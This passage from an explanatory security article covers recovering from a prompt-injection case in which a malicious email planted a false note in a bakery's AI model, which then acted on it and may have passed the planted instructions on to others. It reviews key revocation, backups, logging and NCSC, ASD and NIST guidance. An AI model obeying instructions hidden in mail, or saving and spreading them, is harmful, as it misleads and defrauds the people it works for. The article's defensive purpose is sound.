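Next, she should cancel the assistant's access to mail, files and the bank. An attacker may have copied the digital keys that provide this access, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that stolen keys let an attacker act as a trusted agent. Cancelling the keys shuts out anyone with a copy but leaves the false note in place. The assistant then needs new keys for every connected service before it can work again.

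The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's standard for AI agents, in its *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, calls for ways to halt an agent and restore the last known safe state. The hard part is finding out when the system was last safe. If the malicious email arrived on March 3, a backup from April 1 already contains the false note. The bakery would have to go back to March 2 and lose more than five weeks of genuine notes, unless the software recorded which email each note came from. Someone also has to remove the malicious email before restoring the backup, or the assistant may read it again and save the same note.

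Logs help to establish these dates. David C recommends recording the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. He adds that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal one early. But the logs are another store of confidential mail that the bakery has to protect.

The bookkeeper should tell the bank immediately, because it may be able to stop or recover a payment. She should also tell the mill and everyone the assistant has written to since March 3, because those messages may contain false details or copies of the planted instructions. Warning the recipients can't undo what they have already done, and it may embarrass the bakery, but they would remain at risk without it.

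### What official guidance recommends

In the NCSC's advice, David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, so developers should limit the system's actions with safeguards that don't rely on a language model. He tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. He also says that a task may not suit a language model if the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

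The joint guidance from May 2026, which the NCSC helped to write, goes further, saying that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, it also recommends gradual deployment and human approval for high-impact actions. In a passage that TinyFish quotes, it puts "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. Two months later, the Australian Signals Directorate described low-risk tasks as a starting point, which leaves more room for expansion. Under the stricter May guidance, the bakery's assistant could perhaps prepare payments but shouldn't make them.

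OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models, as David C notes. The ranking helps developers decide what to test first, but a bakery that wants to pay invoices also needs specific controls.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on such controls. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as fully specified sets of security controls adapted to a particular use. Progress has been slow. NIST published the concept paper in August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI in January 2026. It renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*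 still lists single agents and groups of agents only as proposed use cases.
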